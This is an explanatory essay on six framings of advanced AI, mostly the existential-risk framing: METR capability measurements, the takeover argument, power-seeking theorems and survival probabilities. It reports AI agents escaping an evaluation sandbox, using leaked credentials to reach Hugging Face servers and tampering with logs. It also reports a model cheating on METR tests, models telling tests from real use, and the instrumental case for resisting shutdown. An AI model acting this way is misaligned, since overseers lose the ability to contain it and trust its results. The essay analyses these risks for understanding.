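# Six framings of advanced AI: existential risk, normal technology, social power, economic abundance, autonomous computation and posthuman transition

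## What a framing of AI is, and the six in outline

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as writing, programming or planning. Since about 2022, most people have used the term to mean large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text, and the products that companies build on them. People who follow the field agree on much of what these systems can do but disagree about what kind of thing AI is: a threat to human survival, a technology like electricity, an instrument of power, a source of wealth, a computational process that follows its own course, or the start of a successor to humanity. Each of these answers is a framing of AI, and adopting one largely settles which questions to ask, what to count as evidence and who should act.

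### Some basic terms

An AI agent is a model (the trained program) plus software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs it in a loop. The agent takes a step, receives the result and takes another, until it finishes the job or reaches a limit on time or cost. A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through the whole economy and changes many kinds of work. The journalist Derek Thompson gives electricity, the car and the internet as examples in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026).

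Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Developers define it in slightly different ways, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but they typically mean something that does not exist yet. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend, or what is good. These aims can conflict, since a system could perfectly follow a user's terrible wishes. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research, in a loop that may run without people. A partial version, in which AI helps human researchers, already exists.

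### What AI could do in late 2026

By November 2026 the strongest agents could finish some software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, according to new measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months or so. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who ran the measurements at METR, add that such abilities are becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In September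 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days, though people still set the research priorities (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Two months later it said that its agents finish 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks delegated to them (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). That figure seems low beside METR's week-long tasks. Part of the reason is probably that METR has mostly used self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, while everyday research relies on context that an agent lacks. METR also estimated that Anthropic, another leading developer, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the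 evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

### Framings, forecasts, value judgements and metaphors

Scholars of communication have studied framing for decades without agreeing on a definition. The one they cite most comes from the political scientist Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral evaluation or remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters who used it picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and offered American support for the other side as the solution. In *Framing Theory*, De Vreese and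 Lecheler prefer an older definition, in which a frame is a "central organizing idea" that conveys the essence of an issue. The six framings of AI are closest to this older definition.

The best-known demonstration that framing matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain option, but only 22% did when they described the same outcomes as deaths. The two versions were logically equivalent, so only the wording can explain the difference. Framings of AI differ in more than wording. People who hold different framings pay attention to different facts, and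 often disagree about what the facts are.

Now suppose that a company gives a model a programming job that would take a skilled engineer a week, and the model finishes it in an hour. The week fits METR's November result. METR's "time horizon" measures how hard a task is by how long a human expert needs for it, and does not measure how long the machine runs. The hour is a simplification, because it would make the model about forty times faster than the engineer. On the tasks that agents complete, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

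A forecast about this event would be a claim about what comes next, for instance that within two years a model will do a year's work in the same hour. Time will show whether it is right. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world and have no AI. A person who fears AI and a person who expects to get rich from it can both accept this forecast, but they will make rather different plans.

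A value judgement is a claim that the event is good or bad, such as that it is good for the customer, who pays less, or bad for the engineer. Here too, people who share a framing can disagree. Two people may both see AI as an instrument of power but disagree completely about who should control it.

A metaphor describes the event in terms borrowed from something else. "Research intern" is a metaphor to which OpenAI attaches a literal definition, but other metaphors come without one. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) discusses the habit of calling a model's false statements "hallucinations". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to that word because it belongs to minds that perceive things. A framing doesn't have to use a metaphor. For example, "AI is a general-purpose technology" is a literal classification, true or false as it stands.

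Most framings of AI combine a forecast, a value judgement and a metaphor. Calling AI an existential risk means that it could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This framing forecasts that people may build systems they cannot control, and judges that such a loss would be bad enough to justify giving up a great deal to avoid it. It usually comes with metaphors as well. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, lists several, including the machine that turns all of Earth's resources into paper clips and the shoggoth, a servant in horror fiction that rebels against its makers. People who call AI a normal technology forecast that its effects will resemble those of earlier inventions, judge that the familiar harms deserve most of the attention,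 and compare AI to electricity. Those who speak of abundance predict falling prices, regard wider access to skilled work as a great good, and describe intelligence as a metered utility.

### The six framings

Here is the model's hour of work again, in one sentence for each framing.

- Existential risk: A system that its makers do not fully understand has done a week of expert work faster than anyone could check it, and a later one may design its own replacement.
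- Normal technology: A firm has acquired a faster tool for one kind of task, and will spend years rearranging its work around the tool and deciding who answers for the mistakes.
- Social power: The company that owns the model can now sell what the engineer used to sell, and the engineer is in a weaker position to bargain.
- Economic abundance: A week of skilled work has become cheap enough for people who could never have paid an engineer.
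- Autonomous computation: A process has gone through a very long series of steps that no person chose, to a result that no person could have worked out much sooner by other means.
- Posthuman transition: Something that descends from human culture, and is not human, has done work that only humans could do before, and its own descendants may one day take humanity's place.

Nobody in this list disputes the job, the week or the hour, but each sentence has a different subject (a system, a firm, an owner, a price, a process, a descendant), and an investigator would collect different evidence for each. Someone starting from the third sentence will want ownership records and wage data, which are of little use to someone starting from the fifth.

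| Framing | What AI is | Central question | Typical proponents | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A potential rival that people may be unable to control | Can people build superintelligence, or avoid building it, without losing their future? | AI safety researchers; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Slow or stop the most dangerous development; solve alignment first |
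| Normal technology | A general-purpose technology, like electricity | How quickly will organisations adopt it, and how will institutions adapt? | The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Resilience: preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it |
| Social power | An instrument with which some people gain control over others | Who owns it, who decides, and who bears the cost? | Critics of the technology industry, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru | Limits on corporate power, compulsory transparency, publicly run AI |
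| Economic abundance | A source of cheap intelligence, and so of wealth | How soon can everyone have it? | AI companies and investors, such as Reid Hoffman | Build faster, remove obstacles, spread the gains |
| Autonomous computation | A computational process with its own course | What can anyone know or steer before the process has run? | The physicist Stephen Wolfram; some philosophers of technology | Experiment, observe, and set limits around the process |
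| Posthuman transition | The start of a successor to humanity | What should come after humans, if anything? | The roboticist Hans Moravec; the computer scientist Richard Sutton; transhumanists | Varies: welcome the successor, merge with it, or shape its values |

The names in the fourth column show where each framing is easiest to find, but many people use two or three framings in one document. In its September announcement, OpenAI made an abundance argument, that automated research could lower the cost of advanced intelligence for people worldwide. It also warned in the same text that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision must depend on preserving human control.

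"Autonomous computation" and "posthuman transition" are labels for families of views rather than single schools, and many of the people they group together would be surprised by the grouping. The first covers people who start from computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose outcome no method can find much more quickly than running it. It also covers people who have no interest in that idea but hold that technology as a whole develops by a logic of its own. The second covers people who would be glad to see AI inherit the world, people who hope to become posthuman themselves (beings that descend from humans or their technology but no longer have human capacities or a human way of life), and some who simply expect a transition and would like it to go well.

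### From three factions to "super intelligence"

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The same year, Schneier and Sanders sorted the people arguing about AI into only three factions. The "doomsayers" feared that a superintelligent system would escape control and destroy humanity. The "reformers" were concerned with existing harms, such as biased policing and hiring software, or badly paid contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI. The "warriors" spoke of national security and an arms race with China, some sincerely and others, in Schneier and Sanders's view, for the money. Schneier and Sanders advised readers to listen for each camp's vocabulary, because one talked about safety, another about ethics or integrity, and others about security or economics. They sided largely with the reformers, and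 argued that the debate was also a contest over control, resources and accountability.

"Doomsayers" is a less friendly name for people who hold the existential-risk framing. The reformers, along with Schneier and Sanders, belong mostly under social power. So do the warriors in a way, although their concern is the power of states. Abundance had a minor place in the 2023 account, through Hoffman's call to accelerate technology. Nobody in that account argued for seeing AI as a normal technology.

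Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. A year later, Thompson described the most urgent policy disputes as disagreements about whether AI is normal. In Thompson's account, one side expects AI's effects to follow the pattern of earlier inventions, and the other expects recursive self-improvement to break that pattern. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had by then estimated a 60% chance that AI would reach the self-improvement threshold by 2028.

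The argument over AI safety returned to the front pages in September 2026. Sinha, who reckons this has happened at least once a year since the pause letter, names two triggers. During an evaluation, AI agents had got past the barriers around their test environment, used leaked credentials to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with the logs. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

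President Donald Trump replied in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September. He compared the warnings to a hoax and promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. He also announced that American documents would now use the term "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake and it is not fake". Walker (2026) adds in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump had already polled followers on a new name, at a time of protests over data centres and worry about jobs. Walker says it was unclear whether Trump meant to refer to the existing concept of superintelligence.

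The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 29 September. It applies to the correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents of every executive department and agency. Giella reports that the order defines the new term by referring to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That definition seems broad enough to include a spam filter. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

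When the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues sought funding for a summer workshop in 1955, McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, then the dominant approach, as Sinha recounts. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, observed that a frame is most powerful once people have built it into a standard term, because anyone who then uses another word risks losing credibility or not being understood. The new name, "Super Intelligence", had not reached that point by early December. Trump had called people who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, and federal agencies mostly complied, but the State Department was using both terms on a single web page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old name. Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, said that Congress would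 reserve "SI" for models at or near actual superintelligence. For now, "Super Intelligence" in a federal document can mean any AI system, while the single word "superintelligence" keeps its older, much narrower sense.

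## AI as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential for a good future. Extinction is the clearest case. Another is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Whether this meets Bostrom's definition depends on how much of the future's value is lost along with human control. A disaster does not meet the definition, however many people die, if the survivors can rebuild, as they did in Europe after the Black Death killed at least a third of the population.

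*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) shows that writers on both sides of the debate blur these distinctions. Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, while Buolamwini, a critic, moves between lethal weapons and structural violence. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction. That definition is clear, but it leaves out futures in which people survive but have no power, which many versions of the argument are about.

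The worst outcomes could come about in two ways. People could use AI to do terrible things, such as designing a pathogen, or AI systems could pursue goals of their own and people could lose control of them. The second is more distinctive of this framing, since someone who sees AI as an ordinary technology can also worry about AI-designed pathogens.

### The argument for takeover

The argument has many versions. Most of them need something like these five premises:

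1. People can build AI systems that far exceed human abilities, and may do so soon.
2. These systems will pursue goals.
3. Present training methods do not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intend.
4. Most of the goals it might have instead would give it a reason to gain power and keep it.
5. People could not stop such a system.

If all five are true, humanity would probably lose control of the future by building these systems soon. Calling that loss an existential catastrophe requires a further judgement about value, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats as a separate premise.

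People who take the argument seriously disagree widely about how likely its conclusion is. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps had come true. The product is a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and mean it literally.

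### How soon superhuman systems could arrive

The working week that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is a "50% time horizon", meaning the strongest models succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), and has grown faster since. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured had a horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed then that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. A model released soon afterwards measured about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

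These numbers are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At that time, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The November update added longer tasks.

The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. It is a poor measure between about 2 and 30 minutes, because tasks across that range are almost equally hard for AI. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the curve somewhat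 less impressive, but not recent progress, since above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

The bigger doubt is about which tasks METR can measure. Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then reward correct answers automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

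METR's assessment of Anthropic bears more directly on "soon", because AI that speeds up AI research could shorten every other forecast. A small METR team spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) has the fullest public summary. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, as Ben Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth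 in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check the bottleneck finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

If AI research doubles in speed, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If the speed then stays constant, AI improves at twice the old pace. But if each further year's worth of progress takes half as long as the one before (six months, then three, then six weeks), the total time never exceeds twelve months, however much progress is made. This is roughly the reasoning behind the subtitle of Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Nobody knows whether it will. Improvements could become harder to find faster than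 AI gets better at finding them, and research could come to depend on the kind of judgement that models still lack. Even so, it has become difficult to dismiss superhuman AI as a distant prospect.

### Whether these systems will have goals

Christian Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that companies have good commercial reasons to build agents, since a system that can carry out a long plan unaided can replace paid labour. An agent that spends hours fixing a program, and finds another approach when the first fails, is in some sense pursuing a goal.

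The takeover argument needs a stronger assumption, usually that an AI system is a maximiser, meaning that it has a stable ranking of all possible outcomes and always picks the action with the best expected result. Some theorists hold that training will push any sufficiently capable system in this direction, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Tarsney assumes maximisation for the sake of the mathematics but doubts this argument for it. Present agents seem to pursue their current task with no clear goal beyond it. Longer tasks may give them broader goals, or may only extend the time they spend pursuing each task.

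### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim about training is that engineers grow an AI rather than craft it. Engineers choose the data and write the training program. The program has the model predict the next word in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the real word, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. In later stages, it rewards answers that people like or tasks that the model completes. Nobody chooses the numbers directly or can yet identify a model's goals by inspecting them. Training therefore selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different motives could produce the same behaviour.

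Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite comparison is with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but humans came to want things that were only correlated with reproduction in the ancestral environment, such as sweet food and sex. Once they were clever enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to satisfy its own accidental preferences in ways at least as far from what its makers intended, and to have no particular use for people.

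The philosopher William MacAskill replied in a review that developers have far more control than evolution had, since they can inspect a model, test it in situations of their choosing and retrain it when they dislike the result. He also objected that an AI could have imperfect goals that don't call for taking over. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, disputed the claim that humanity gets only one try. In her view, that claim relies on a sudden leap in capability, which the book hardly defends, and if progress is more gradual, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. The book's partial answer is that all of the testing happens before any system is able to win a fight with humanity, but the methods have to keep working once one can. The book and its more sympathetic critics probably disagree mainly about how much that difference matters.

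*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (David Thorstad, 2026) collects several of the many small examples of training going wrong. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. This is reward mis-specification, in which designers reward the wrong thing. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

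Thorstad doubts that such failures will scale up to catastrophe, because many of them involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

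This reply shows that the model can identify the right answer, but not that it would act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect any clever system to be able to work out what people want to hear. Tests of behaviour could provide stronger evidence, but they are becoming harder to interpret. Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two apart, often because the setting looks fake (METR's *Notes*). Reward gaming also occurs outside toy systems. In June 2026 METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The evidence seems to support "not reliably" quite well, but there is much less evidence on whether the errors would be large enough for the argument to hold.

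### Why power is useful for almost any goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on. It has similar reasons to acquire money, computing power and information, and to protect its goals from alteration. These aims are useful for a very wide range of ends, so agents with quite different ends will tend to share them, which is called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro developed the idea in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. If it is correct, an AI need not be malicious to resist shutdown.

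Thorstad objects that people conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The strongest, which the takeover argument needs, is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several values might likewise want more resources without being willing to do anything to get them.

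The best-known attempt to prove something stronger is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. They imagine an agent moving between states, each of which carries a reward, and define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns the future. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. A state has high power if an agent could do well from there, on average, across the goals it might have.

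"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that states with more options have at least as much power for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down or end up in any of nine other states, and each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite. It will therefore avoid shutdown nine times in ten.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusions people draw from it. His first objection is that an agent could avoid shutdown without trying to conquer the world. He then replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the world outside, so by the same counting most agents would go there and stay. Either this gives developers an easy safety measure, or an intelligent agent would notice that the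 sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. His last objection is to the shuffling of values. If somebody values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, a shuffle would swap the two values, but that doesn't mean she could easily have ended up with them swapped, because her upbringing was never likely to produce such values.

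This is a strong criticism of the theorem as a forecast. The takeover argument then depends heavily on the claim about training. Counting possible values is a reasonable way to express ignorance if training selects an AI's values more or less at random, but the count is irrelevant if training usually produces values close to what developers intend.

Tarsney, replying in part to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, tries to preserve what is right in the original idea. Tarsney models decisions as a tree in which an agent chooses at some branches and chance decides at others. The agent's utility function (a score for each final outcome) is random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Tarsney proves that power, under several definitions, is convergent in this setting, but also that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. Suppose one option guarantees a choice between two of ten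 outcomes, while another gives an even chance of either choosing freely among all ten or getting one particular outcome, fixed in advance. An agent that is satisfied by only one of the ten will usually take the gamble, but an agent that is happy with nine of them loses nothing by choosing the first option. We therefore can't say which option an agent will treat as more powerful without knowing how demanding it is.

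The difficulty shrinks as the available power grows. An agent with absolute power can bring about whatever outcome it prefers, so no alternative could serve it better. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which unfortunately are the agents people worry about. Tarsney does not endorse the whole takeover argument and is unsure whether alignment will be hard.

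Real systems have so far shown a modest form of power-seeking. During an evaluation, AI agents reached Hugging Face's servers, gaining access that nobody had meant to give them. Pursuing access for the sake of a task is a kind of power-seeking, but nothing in the episode suggests that the agents had a goal of controlling the world.

### Whether people could stop them

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others have suggested that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, or that people would notice it misbehaving and turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues combine these ideas into a "checkpoints" argument that a disaster would have to pass through several stages, and that people could step in at any of them.

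People who see AI as an existential risk doubt that anyone could reliably stop a superintelligence once it exists. By definition, it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could probably earn money, recruit helpers and avoid looking dangerous until it no longer needed human help. This argument can be taken too far, since intelligence alone does not produce physical infrastructure such as power stations. But it would still be unwise to rely on outwitting a system much more intelligent than people. Intervening earlier looks more promising, and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training more powerful AI systems was an attempt to do so.

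Early checkpoints help only if people notice when they have reached them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, read METR's findings as a sign that the company had already passed it. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold at the time. Anthropic may therefore have passed one of the industry's better-marked checkpoints while the people in charge of it were unsure whether they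 had reached it.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne examine how humanity might survive advanced AI. They reduce the case for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two ways.

| Survival story | What happens | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
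|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the dangerous research | 15% | 85% |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | 50% | 50% |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable the systems that would | 30% | 70% |

Doom requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 27%. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of working gets 6%, and someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 66%. If the four stories are equally likely to work, each needs a better than 68% chance to bring the probability of doom below 1%. This exercise is useful for anyone who thinks the risk is negligible, because they have to say which story they are counting on.

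The multiplication is exact if each figure is the chance of failure given that the earlier stories have failed. But people tend to estimate each story on its own, and multiplying those estimates assumes that the failures are independent, which they probably aren't. A system that is good at deception could fool both the researchers checking its goals and the monitors watching its behaviour. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to understand. If it is easy, alignment fails 20% of the time and oversight 40%. If it is hard, alignment fails 80% of the time and oversight always does. The averages are still 50% and 70%, as in the table, but both now fail together 44% of the time instead of 35%, which raises the chance of doom from 27% to 34%.

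Dependence can also lower the risk, because a frightening alignment failure in a weak system might persuade governments to ban stronger ones. Without information about how the failures are connected, the four figures in the table are compatible with any total between zero and 50%. The stories are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for calculating that total.

### Distraction and human frailty

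Many critics dismiss the subject as a diversion without addressing the argument's premises. Swoboda and colleagues set out this objection formally. According to the objection, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer attention towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that do not exist. The critics conclude that it distracts from harms people suffer now, such as biased software and invasions of privacy.

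Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the causal claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They acknowledge some real trade-offs, since money spent on cleaning biased data does nothing about a rogue superintelligence. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Experiments have since tested directly whether concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other. Even if the complaint is entirely correct, it concerns the effects of talking about a risk, and the risk could still be real.

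The argument from human frailty holds that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or gullibility. Society already has good reasons to guard against those, so it has little need to study superintelligence as well. Swoboda and colleagues think this conclusion doesn't follow, because working out which failings matter most may require thinking hard about superintelligence. They also argue that if "frailty" means specific, familiar faults, some disasters could happen without it, for example when researchers working separately each do something sensible but the combination is dangerous. If it covers every decision that contributes to a disaster, the claim is true of all technology and offers no guidance. The argument is right that better regulation and more careful companies would reduce many of the risks from AI, whether or not an AI takeover is likely.

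### The warnings of September 2026

Much of the force of Jacob Coxon's public resignation in September 2026 came from where Coxon worked. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down that same month. The first of several concerns Amodei named was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In a 2025 essay, Evan Hubinger, who led an Anthropic team that tests the company's alignment methods, had argued that current models are fairly well aligned but that the hard part will come with systems too capable for people to supervise directly.

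These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe. Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt, because giving up a job at a leading AI company is expensive. Amodei's position is more awkward, because Anthropic kept building the systems that Amodei was warning about, and a company about to sell shares may benefit if people think its product is immensely powerful. Anthropic has also attracted people worried about AI from its beginning, so one would expect warnings from its staff even if the risk were fairly low.

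Insiders know more than the public about some questions. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two was plausible. An employee who said that autumn that research was accelerating faster than the public realised would have had data to support this. Nobody has comparable data on whether a superhuman system would seize power, because no such system exists. Coxon and Amodei have to rely on the same five premises as everyone else to answer that question.

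## AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from how earlier inventions spread, whereas the takeover argument starts from what an AI system might be able to do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they offer "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present AI as a tool and argue that treating it as a humanlike mind does not help anyone understand its effects on society. They predict that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future, while transforming the economy over decades. Their prescription is that people should keep control of AI, which they believe is possible without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

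Someone can accept one of these and reject another, for example by agreeing that AI is a tool today but expecting that to change within five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call the prediction their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. It extends to a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is now, but no further. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

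### What "normal" does not mean

A technology can be normal in this sense and still have major effects, as electricity and the internet have. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that AI is not like a hammer or a toothbrush and could be as transformative as the industrial revolution.

The effects of a normal technology can still be hard to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companions and "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise, while the election manipulation that many people expected had not happened. They also mention Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over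 AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that the effects of AI will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. The most common misreading is that it predicts AI will stop improving. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, found strange. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, could keep doubling for some time without refuting it. Testing the view requires evidence about what happens after a model is built.

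### From invention to diffusion

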